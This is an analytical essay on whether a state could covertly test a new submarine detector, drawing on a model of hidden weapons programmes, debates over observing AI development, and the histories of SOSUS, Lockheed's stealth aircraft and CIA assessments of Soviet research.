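Suppose a state replaces the magnetic sensor on a patrol aircraft and tests the new one on its own submarine in home waters. The tests need 60 flights in a year, and the state already makes 2,000. If the annual total normally varies by 5 per cent, or about 100 flights, 60 extra would not stand out. The state may not need any extra flights, since the aircraft can carry the sensor on flights it would make anyway.

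Another state could learn more by noticing that the aircraft kept passing over a submarine, but it would have to know where the submarine was, which is the problem the new sensor is meant to solve. Even then, the flights would have an innocent explanation, because crews regularly practise against their own submarines. A spy or an intruder could still find the results, but outside observation would probably not reveal the purpose of the flights or whether the sensor worked. In a similar case, a declassified CIA report mentions only circumstantial evidence that some Soviet aircraft carried an infrared wake detector, according to Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020).

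The state might test a large active sonar in the open ocean, on the scale of Project Artemis, with several ships and a submarine as the target. If the sound were below 100 hertz, the hydrophones that monitor the ocean for nuclear tests would probably record it, and their data go to many governments. Another navy could also send a ship to watch, as the Soviet navy did when the CIA was raising a sunken Soviet submarine. The Moscow Times' *CIA Admits Cold War Salvage of Soviet Nuclear Sub* says the Americans claimed to be doing deep-sea mining experiments.

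A cover story would be harder to maintain for the sonar. Oceanographers also use powerful low-frequency sound, but they don't usually need a submarine to reflect it. Because physicists understand sonar fairly well, a rival could record the signal, measure its strength and estimate how far away the system could detect a submarine. The rival might overestimate the range if the equipment had faults, as Artemis's did. If the system were a passive sensor that used an unknown effect, the rival would have no signal to record and no formula for estimating the range.

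### Testing on the target state's own patrols

A sensor that emits nothing could also measure the target state's submarines on patrol without the crews knowing. IBTimes UK reports that a Soviet submarine with SOKS followed an American one undetected for six days.

But the target state knows where its own boats were, so it can compare their logs with the tracks of foreign aircraft. Suppose a boat patrols an area of a million square kilometres, and an aircraft flies 5,000 kilometres through it on each flight. The strip within one kilometre of the aircraft's track makes up 1 per cent of the area, so in 200 flights along random tracks, the aircraft should pass within that distance of the boat about twice. The chance of 12 or more such passes by coincidence is about one in 700,000.

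The US Navy seems to have noticed a pattern of this kind. *CIA Studies Sub Vulnerability* (Woodward and Babcock, 1985) reports that the Navy's ocean surveillance analysts thought Soviet aircraft were finding American missile submarines. The National Security Agency also issued a report based on intercepted messages from Soviet patrol aircraft, but later withdrew it. One source said the messages had turned out to be a deception, meant to convince the Americans that the Soviet Union had found their submarines. Another attributed the withdrawal to pressure from the Navy. A target state may therefore be unable to tell a working detector from a bluff, even when it knows where its own submarines were.

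The searching state can avoid a suspicious pattern by choosing its flight paths without regard to where the submarines are. In the example, it would then pass over the boat on only one flight in 100, so it would need about 2,900 flights for 29 encounters. A satellite is much better because its orbit takes it over the whole ocean anyway, so its passes over submarines reveal no special interest in them.

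The harder part is finding out where the submarines were when the satellite passed. If the searching state locates them with its new sensor, the test is circular. Tracking them by sonar works better on noisier boats and may reveal the search, and photographs of ports show only the start and end of each patrol.

Stolen patrol logs would solve this problem. They would give the searching state the submarines' exact positions over months or years for which it already had satellite data, without any new activity at sea. A spy in the target state's navy or an intruder in its computers could provide the logs. The Soviet Union may have had access to secrets of this kind. Woodward and Babcock write that the alleged Walker spy ring, which included at least four current and former American Navy men, could have compromised information about how the Navy's submarines evade detection.

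A state with good enough spies could therefore test a passive satellite sensor on the target state's submarines almost without a trace. The spies' theft would be the step most likely to reveal the test.

### A model of hidden weapons programmes

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a related contest between states that secretly build nuclear weapons and those that try to catch them. They give the technology that helps a state build weapons unnoticed a score, P, and the technology for detecting such programmes a score, D. The difference between them is the Relative Advantage Index:

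RAI = P − D

In 2025 P is 20 and D is 50, so the detectors lead by 30 points. Allison and Herzog chose these scores, which aren't direct measurements, to reflect a widely held view that detection has the advantage today.

P grows along an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then more slowly as it approaches a ceiling of 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5 × e^(−gt))

Here t is the time in years and g is the growth rate. D rises in steps, because governments tend to improve detection after a crisis. In the basic version, it gains five points after three years and four more after seven. The chance that the detectors discover a programme is

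Pr = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

This is about 98 per cent when the detectors lead by 10 points and about 12 per cent when they trail by 10. It never falls below 10 per cent.

States start secret programmes at a rate of λ = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. In some versions of the model, a large lead for concealment tempts more states to try:

λ = 0.05 × [1 + 3 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (RAI − 40)))]

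At a lead of 40 points, the rate is 2.5 times the basic rate. Adding up λ × (1 − Pr) over ten years gives R, the expected number of programmes that are not discovered.

Allison and Herzog compare three growth rates for P, which they describe as doubling times of 36, 25 and 7 months. They also test a "moonshot", in which governments quickly make three larger improvements to detection. The results for R are:

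| Growth of P | Basic version | With moonshot | With temptation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI (36 months) | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI (25 months) | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI (7 months) | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

The chance of at least one undiscovered programme is 1 − e^(−R), which is 16 per cent for the first figure in the table and 76 per cent for the highest.

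R is close to 0.045 times the number of years for which concealment leads, because the chance of discovery drops steeply around an RAI of zero. This rule reproduces the basic results. With limited AI, concealment takes the lead after 6.3 years and keeps it for the remaining 3.7, so the rule gives 0.045 × 3.7, or 0.17. With transformative AI, concealment takes the lead after 1.1 years, and the moonshot delays this by only about four months. The model's results therefore depend mostly on when the two curves cross, which is determined by assumed starting scores and growth rates.

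One of Allison and Herzog's results also seems to be wrong. They write that raising the minimum chance of discovery from 10 to 15 per cent would halve R in the fastest cases. But in their equations R is proportional to one minus this minimum, so it would fall by only about 6 per cent.

Commercial AI may improve steadily while intelligence agencies adopt new methods in bursts. In submarine research, even a short delay can matter a great deal when the two sides are nearly even.

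The detectors' initial lead probably does not apply here. It exists mainly because a bomb needs nuclear material, and making that material takes large plants or produces emissions that others can detect. Developing a new submarine sensor needs no comparable material. It is more like the final assembly of a nuclear weapon, which Allison and Herzog say can take place in small laboratories and is difficult to observe. Most states have also promised not to build nuclear weapons and accept inspections, but no treaty bans better magnetometers. The attempt rate has no clear counterpart either, because several navies do this research continuously.

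The model also uses a single chance of discovery, but the state that owns the submarines needs to learn several things. Suppose that state has a 90 per cent chance of noticing the flights, then a 30 per cent chance of learning their purpose, and then a 20 per cent chance of learning whether the sensor worked. It would learn the purpose 27 per cent of the time and the result about 5 per cent of the time.

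### Whether rivals could watch the AI programme

The target state could also watch for the superhuman scientist itself. In their proposal for preventing an AI race, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that comes close to a monopoly on superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It depends on each state knowing roughly how far the others have got in developing AI.

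Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that other states would know about a breakthrough in AI. Counting chips and data centres can mislead, because better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that it had developed much more cheaply than its American rivals had developed theirs. Progress may also be too fast for spies to follow, and the work may be spread across many laboratories. A state could therefore miss a real breakthrough, or wrongly infer one when a rival was stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service.

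*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a superintelligence project would be extremely hard to hide because rivals could monitor its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. It notes that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. It also acknowledges that hiding a project could become easier if developers no longer needed the very largest data centres. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes a step in that direction, a Google DeepMind method for training one model across several distant sites with a hundredth of the usual communication between them.

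Katzke and Futerman argue convincingly that a rival would notice a huge project, while Arnold is more concerned with whether the rival could tell how close the project was to success. Military secrecy makes both harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that states may not detect work inside military facilities, though worried insiders might report it. The forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives another possible obstacle to secrecy, which is that a company may need to offer its latest model to many customers to improve it. This obstacle would not apply to a submarine sensor, because it has no customers.

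Rivals may act without being certain. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that states would probably threaten to sabotage any AI project they perceived as an imminent threat to their survival. But it is hard to tell when a project becomes such a threat. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. A submarine sensor may improve gradually from useless to dangerous, so research on one has no comparable line.

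Even so, knowing that a rival has a superhuman scientist would be a strong warning. The target state could assume that the scientist was working on submarine detection, among many other things, and start to adapt without seeing any trials, though it wouldn't know which effect to guard against.

### How AI helps each side

AI helps the searching state by reducing the number of trials and the number of people who know about them. It could also plan the remaining trials to look like routine patrols. Scher adds that AI researchers are much harder to detect than human ones, because a state can copy them easily and small models can run on ordinary computers.

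The target state can use AI to search satellite images, shipping records, purchases and intercepted messages. A trial that looks exactly like a routine patrol provides no evidence (a likelihood ratio of 1), but few programmes leave only one kind of trace. Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a secret programme exists, then finds ten weak clues, each twice as likely to appear if the programme exists as if it doesn't. If the clues are independent, they raise the odds to about even. No human team could compare every purchase, flight and staff change in a country, but an AI might. The searching state could run the same analysis on itself first, and remove or imitate the clues it found.

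The target state may gain more from a superhuman scientist of its own than from better surveillance. It could ask the scientist what might reveal its submarines, then test the answers on its own boats, much as the US Navy's security programme already does. If it found the same effect as its rival, it could measure how vulnerable its boats were without knowing anything about the rival's experiments. This works only if its AI is good enough to find the effect in time.

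## How well past detection and stealth programmes kept their tests secret

The longer a state can hide its trials of a new submarine detector, the less time the target state gets to change its boats or the way they patrol. The closest precedent is SOSUS, the American network of hydrophones on the sea floor. The US Navy demonstrated it against a submarine in 1952 and did not officially explain its purpose until 1991. American stealth aircraft and Soviet research on finding submarines without sound are also useful precedents, because outsiders learned about them in different ways.

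### From TNT to a listening network

In October 1937 the geophysicist Maurice Ewing set off ten-pound blocks of TNT in the North Atlantic to measure seabed sediment. He found that the low-frequency echoes travelled a long way with little loss. According to Merrill, a retired naval engineer who wrote a history of SOSUS, Ewing later reasoned that such sound should travel great distances if its source was at the right depth.

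Warmth near the surface and high pressure far below both speed sound up, so it travels slowest at a depth in between. Sound that leaves this depth at a shallow angle bends back towards it, avoiding the surface and the sea floor, where it would lose energy. Sound that spreads in all directions becomes 100 times weaker when the distance grows tenfold, but sound that stays near this depth becomes only about ten times weaker, not counting what the water absorbs.

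Ewing and J. L. Worzel tested the idea in the spring of 1944. They hung a hydrophone from a research vessel near the Bahamas while a Navy ship up to 900 miles away dropped four-pound charges set to explode at 4,000 feet. Receivers at Dakar in West Africa, about 2,000 miles away, also picked up the explosions easily. This confirmed the theory, but an explosion is far louder than a submarine. When the Navy recorded its own submarines at Ewing's Bermuda station in 1949, it detected them at ranges that varied from about two miles to 100 miles.

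In 1950 a three-month study at MIT recommended spending $10 million a year on hydrophones that could detect submarines at long range. Bell Laboratories adapted a machine for analysing speech to print the frequencies in underwater sound over time. A steady engine would appear on the paper as a line. The engineers first tried a few hydrophones in shallow water near New York Harbour, then laid a 1,000-foot line of 40 hydrophones off Eleuthera in the Bahamas.

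On 29 April 1952 the engineers demonstrated the system to admirals and other senior officers. An American diesel submarine snorkelled away from the island and made a box-shaped manoeuvre every 25 miles, so the engineers could compare its known movements with the paper traces. According to Ross (2006), in *Experiences of a Civilian Submariner*, the submarine had instructions to run two diesels at the same speed. The officers were convinced, and in June the Navy ordered six stations.

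### Listening for the wrong submarines

The demonstration had shown that the network could hear an American submarine. The first station began operating in September 1954, but for eight years its analysts did not know what a snorkelling Soviet submarine sounded like at long range. Nearly all their reference recordings came from Soviet boats on the surface, according to Rule (2012) in *Faulty Intelligence Nearly "Sank" SOSUS During the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

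The Soviet diesel submarines that sailed towards Cuba in 1962 snorkelled on a single outer propeller to save fuel. To keep a straight course, their crews had to hold the rudder at an angle, which disturbed the water around the propeller and made it much noisier. At long range, analysts picked up this noise instead of the engine lines they expected. American naval schools had also taught that some Soviet diesel submarines had four-stroke engines, but all those likely to reach American waters had two-stroke ones.

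The Navy recognised the sounds only after its blockade had thinned out merchant shipping, leaving few other explanations. It sent an aircraft to one of the strange contacts, and the crew saw a snorkel above the water. A hydrophone dropped from the aircraft picked up the same sound.

A review in 1964 and 1965 showed that the earlier detections had been worth little. *SOSUS/IUSS*, a log of the network's history by Castillo, Holdzkom and Smock, records that about 30 supposed Soviet targets from 1955 to 1962 were still available for checking and that the reviewers accepted one.

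Analysts also rejected a real detection. In July 1962 the station on Barbados reported a Soviet nuclear submarine about 3,000 nautical miles away, but the Navy's analysis centre decided it was an American oil tanker. Evidence of the mistake emerged in 1964, when someone in naval intelligence found a patrol report from the British submarine HMS *Oberon*, which had heard a Soviet nuclear submarine in a matching position a few hours after Barbados lost contact.

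This history supports the sceptics on validation, since ten years of work with friendly submarines had not prepared the network for Soviet ones. But it also shows that a navy can do the remaining validation without being noticed. The stations only listened, so the Soviet Union could not have noticed the analysts correcting their mistakes. In 1961 the Navy had also tracked its first missile submarine, USS *George Washington*, on a transit to Britain that would have looked to outsiders like any other voyage.

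### How the secret of SOSUS came out

The Navy could not hide the cable ships or the shore stations, some of which had more than 100 staff, so it explained them with a cover story, which IUSSCAA's *SOSUS Unclassified Cover Story* reproduces. According to this story, the stations gathered information on currents, temperature and salinity faster and more cheaply than ships could. The Navy acknowledged that the information was useful against submarines and left out only that the stations were listening for them.

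This was a good cover story because it was mostly plausible and partly true. A visitor who found out about the hydrophones would not have disproved it, because oceanographers use hydrophones too.

The network became harder to hide once the Navy started using it. According to the second part of Merrill's history, American aircraft broadcast the positions of Soviet submarines uncoded during the Cuban crisis, and the submarines' crews heard the broadcasts. The Soviet navy could have concluded that its submarines were being detected, even if it did not know how.

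In January 1968, North Korea captured the American intelligence ship *Pueblo*, which may have been carrying secret SOSUS data. In February, Time's *Russia* described two networks of sonar cables, "called Caesar and Sosus". They were actually the same system, and Caesar was the unclassified name for building and installing it. Military Periscope's *SOSUS (Sound Surveillance System)* says that Robert McNamara, defense secretary until that February, was the first to acknowledge the system publicly, and that Soviet magazines first revealed where the hydrophones were. By 1981 unclassified accounts listed 36 installations, but the Navy kept to its cover story for another ten years.

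The Navy did not know about its most damaging loss. From 1967 John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, sold the Soviet Union material that let it decipher American naval messages. According to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*, this access lasted until 1984 without the senders realising it. An *Undersea Warfare* article reproduced by the Submarine Force Museum lists details of SOSUS among the things he could provide. Messages that sent aircraft and ships after Soviet submarines could also have shown how often the network succeeded, which nobody could have learned by inspecting a cable.

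The FBI arrested Walker in 1985. He said he might have kept spying if not for his former wife, according to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014).

Soviet submarines could still be tracked years after the Soviets learned about the network. In 1978, 11 years after Walker began spying, satellites, Norwegian intelligence and a SOSUS array off Norway helped the US submarine *Batfish* intercept a Soviet missile submarine. *Batfish* then followed it for 44 days without a break. The Los Angeles Times (1985) dates the Soviet emphasis on quieter submarines to about 1975. Navies replace submarines over decades, so stolen test results may come too late to protect those already at sea.

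Captains could react sooner. *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS* (Rule, 2013) quotes a Russian-written book on how they did it. They hid beside noisy merchant ships, slowed to their quietest speed near the listening arrays, and changed course from time to time. But all three measures depended on knowing that submarines were being detected by their sound, and the first two also depended on knowing roughly where somebody was listening.

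### Stealth aircraft

Although American stealth aircraft were designed to hide from sensors and SOSUS was a sensor system for finding hidden submarines, both programmes began with a calculation and had to show at full scale that it held for a real vehicle. The aircraft's builders also had to keep the Soviet Union from learning enough to adapt its radars.

The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev openly published an important part of the theory behind stealth aircraft in Moscow in 1962. He showed how to calculate the way radio waves scatter from the edges of an object, which older methods calculated poorly. Soviet officials apparently saw little military value in the work. The US Air Force had it translated in 1971, and a few years later Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at the aircraft company Lockheed, used it in a computer program that predicted the radar echo of a whole aircraft. The program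 worked on shapes made of flat panels because the computers of the time were not powerful enough to do the calculations for complicated curves.

The aircraft's designers needed an enormous reduction in the echo, because radar range falls only with its fourth root:

R₂ / R₁ = (σ₂ / σ₁)^(1/4)

The range at which a radar can detect an aircraft is proportional to the fourth root of the size of the aircraft's echo, so an aircraft with a ten-thousandth of the usual echo can still be detected at a tenth of the usual range.

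In 1975 and 1976 Lockheed put models on poles outdoors and aimed radars at them. Ben Rich, who then ran the company's secret design office, later recalled that the echoes matched the program's predictions. At one test range, the pole reflected more than the model, so the engineers had to build a better pole before they could measure the model's echo.

Two small test aircraft, code-named Have Blue, followed. The first flew from a closed base in the Nevada desert on 1 December 1977. The pair made 88 flights, including tests against radars, before they crashed in 1978 and 1979. Rich recalled a flight on which three screws stood less than an eighth of an inch above the surface and made the aircraft show up strongly on radar. Theory could have predicted the effect of a raised screw, but somebody had to fly the aircraft to discover that screws had been left loose.

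Lockheed's stealth programme is probably the best precedent for a superhuman scientist who works mostly by calculation. Lockheed got from a published theory to a flying aircraft with few surprises about the basic physics. But a flat metal panel in air is much simpler than a wake in layered water. Lockheed also chose the panels itself, while a state searching for another state's submarines cannot choose their shape.

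The Air Force also had an easier place to test than the open ocean, which nobody can close to foreign ships. The Air Force could close the land and airspace around the base, keep aircraft in hangars when Soviet satellites passed, and fly at night. But a single clear photograph of Have Blue would have revealed the idea of using flat panels.

The general idea of stealth aircraft became public less than three years after Have Blue's first flight. On 22 August 1980, after a series of press leaks, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States could build aircraft that existing air defences could not successfully intercept. The F-117, the attack aircraft that Lockheed developed from Have Blue, first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983. The Pentagon first acknowledged it and released a photograph on 10 November 1988, partly so that crews could start flying it in daylight.

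In the years between, outsiders knew the purpose of the work but got the design wrong. In July 1986 an F-117 crashed in a California forest, and reporters concluded from the guards around the site that it was a stealth aircraft. The same year, a toy company sold a plastic kit of the supposed stealth fighter, with smooth curves where the real one had flat panels. Public sources don't show how much Soviet intelligence knew. In one known case, a Northrop engineer tried to sell it stealth documents in 1984, but the buyers were FBI agents.

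### How the CIA judged Soviet research

American intelligence tried to uncover Soviet research on detecting submarines without sound. The CIA's *Trends in Soviet Antisubmarine Warfare Capabilities* (1965) shows that its knowledge was uneven. The agency could list three operating frequency bands for Soviet active sonars, including 14 to 16 kilohertz. It estimated that magnetic detectors on Soviet aircraft worked at 600 to 900 feet. One of the latest Soviet sonobuoys, the floating hydrophones that aircraft drop, had also been recovered.

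For other effects, the CIA could list only the subjects of Soviet basic research, which were nuclear radiation, infrared and visible light, electromagnetic effects, water motion and surface films. The agency had no evidence that this work was close to producing a practical detector, and had noted no experiments at sea that involved both these effects and submarines.

Four years later, according to Hackaday, some Soviet submarines carried the wake sensor SOKS. Soviet engineers must have tested it behind a submarine before fitting it to the fleet. Either they ran all those tests after the CIA's report of October 1965, or the agency had missed some. The CIA's statement that it had noted no experiments was therefore weak evidence that there were none.

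A later CIA report, which Hackaday dates to 1973, covered many more possible detection methods. Submarine reactors give off neutrons, but water absorbs nearly all of them within a short distance. They also give off antineutrinos, which pass easily through water but are hard to detect because they pass through detectors almost as easily. The CIA had no evidence of a Soviet antineutrino detector but did not rule one out. Soviet scientists claimed to have tracked their own nuclear submarines by radioactive traces in the water, but the CIA found no sign that the Soviet navy used the method in operations.

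The analysts could judge the methods by physics and by how the Soviet navy behaved. A 1974 intelligence report quoted in *How the Soviet Union Snooped Waters for Enemy Subs* concluded that none of the methods was likely to work at long range. This judgement was reasonable, but it could cover only the effects the analysts had thought of.

A rival's behaviour is good evidence of whether it has a working detector only if it would use one. The US Navy revealed a good deal by using SOSUS every day, but a country saving a detector for a single disarming strike would reveal little. Suppose analysts start at even odds that a rival's detector works. If they would notice its use 80 per cent of the time when it works, and never when it doesn't, then seeing no use lowers the probability that it works from 50 to about 17 per cent. If the rival is saving it for a surprise attack, and analysts would therefore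 notice its use only 10 per cent of the time, seeing no use lowers the probability only to about 47 per cent.

The Soviet navy may have had one success with SOKS, when one of its submarines followed an American submarine for six days. Hackaday reports that the American vessel was a missile submarine and that the Soviet crew probably tracked it by its wake. But a submarine has to find a wake before it can follow it, so the episode doesn't show that SOKS could be used to search an ocean.

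A later American assessment, *Soviet oceanographic synthetic aperture radar (SAR) research*, examined each part of a possible radar detector. The Soviet Union was very strong in the theory and measurement of water flow, and could fly the radars on aircraft and spacecraft. It seemed to be lacking only in digital processing of the radar signals. That would worry a target state today, because a superhuman scientist could develop that processing in a data centre. GeoGarage similarly suggests that faster computers may have improved SOKS considerably.

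The United States also ran secret trials in the 1980s. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stealthy Soviet Subs Have US Detection Experts Scurrying* reported in 1989 that the CIA had been testing ways to find Soviet submarines at sea since the middle of the decade.

### Watching the tests, or hearing about them

The delays between first trial and disclosure for the American programmes were roughly as follows. Disclosure dates taken from the press are the latest possible, since earlier reports may exist.

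| Programme | First trial | In the press by | Delay | Official disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOSUS | April 1952, at Eleuthera | February 1968 | 16 years | March 1991 | 39 years |
| Stealth aircraft | December 1977, first flight | August 1980 | Under 3 years | November 1988 | 11 years |
| CIA submarine detection | Mid-1980s | 1989 | About 4 years | Unknown | Unknown |

Soviet research doesn't fit the table because the dates of its first trials are unknown. The experiments at Loch Linnhe don't belong there either, because the scientists published their results within about two years.

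A target state's government may learn about a programme much sooner than the public does, and the delay before it learns is the one that matters to that state. The Soviet Union probably had good information on SOSUS by the late 1960s, at least 15 years after the Eleuthera trial. For stealth the delay was at most three years, but the Soviet Union learned from Brown's announcement only that the aircraft worked. A searching state could need from a year or two to more than a decade of trials before it trusted a detector, so either delay might be long enough to complete them.

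There is no known account of a foreign observer discovering SOSUS or stealth by watching the tests. A spy, journalists, officials and the Navy's own use of the network exposed SOSUS. Leaks and an official announcement exposed stealth, and a crash later gave reporters more information. The CIA did learn from watching Soviet equipment, but mainly from sonars that emitted sound and from hardware already in service. None of these observations showed how well a passive sensor had performed in a trial.

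This suggests that a target state should put more effort into placing a spy than into photographing every research ship. SOSUS had 2,400 officers and technicians at its peak, and one communications specialist, Walker, was enough to betray it. A state that gave such work to an AI would have fewer people who could leak it, but Walker's case suggests that it might not notice stolen files for years.

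### The programmes nobody knows about

These cases are a poor sample because they include only programmes that became public. Suppose 100 secret programmes began 40 years ago, each with a 2 per cent chance of exposure every year. About 55 would be public by now, and a historian who studied only those would find that they stayed secret for 18 years on average. The average for all 100, once the rest were exposed, would be 50 years.

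Governments also have less reason to keep a method secret if it failed, so failures such as NIDAR may be easier to read about than successes. In a CIA report from the early 1970s, several pages near the assessment of Soviet detection methods are still blacked out, according to Hackaday.

The record can also make secrecy look better than it was. An intelligence service that discovers a rival's trial usually keeps quiet, because announcing the discovery would lead the rival to hide better. The US Navy waited until 2000 to release even a censored account of the *Batfish*'s 1978 pursuit. Soviet observers could have watched Have Blue or the SOSUS cable ships and understood more than public documents show.

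Even if the public accounts of SOSUS and stealth are complete, two cases are weak evidence of how often foreign observers discover such programmes by watching their tests. If observers discovered half of all such programmes this way, two chosen at random would both escape one time in four.
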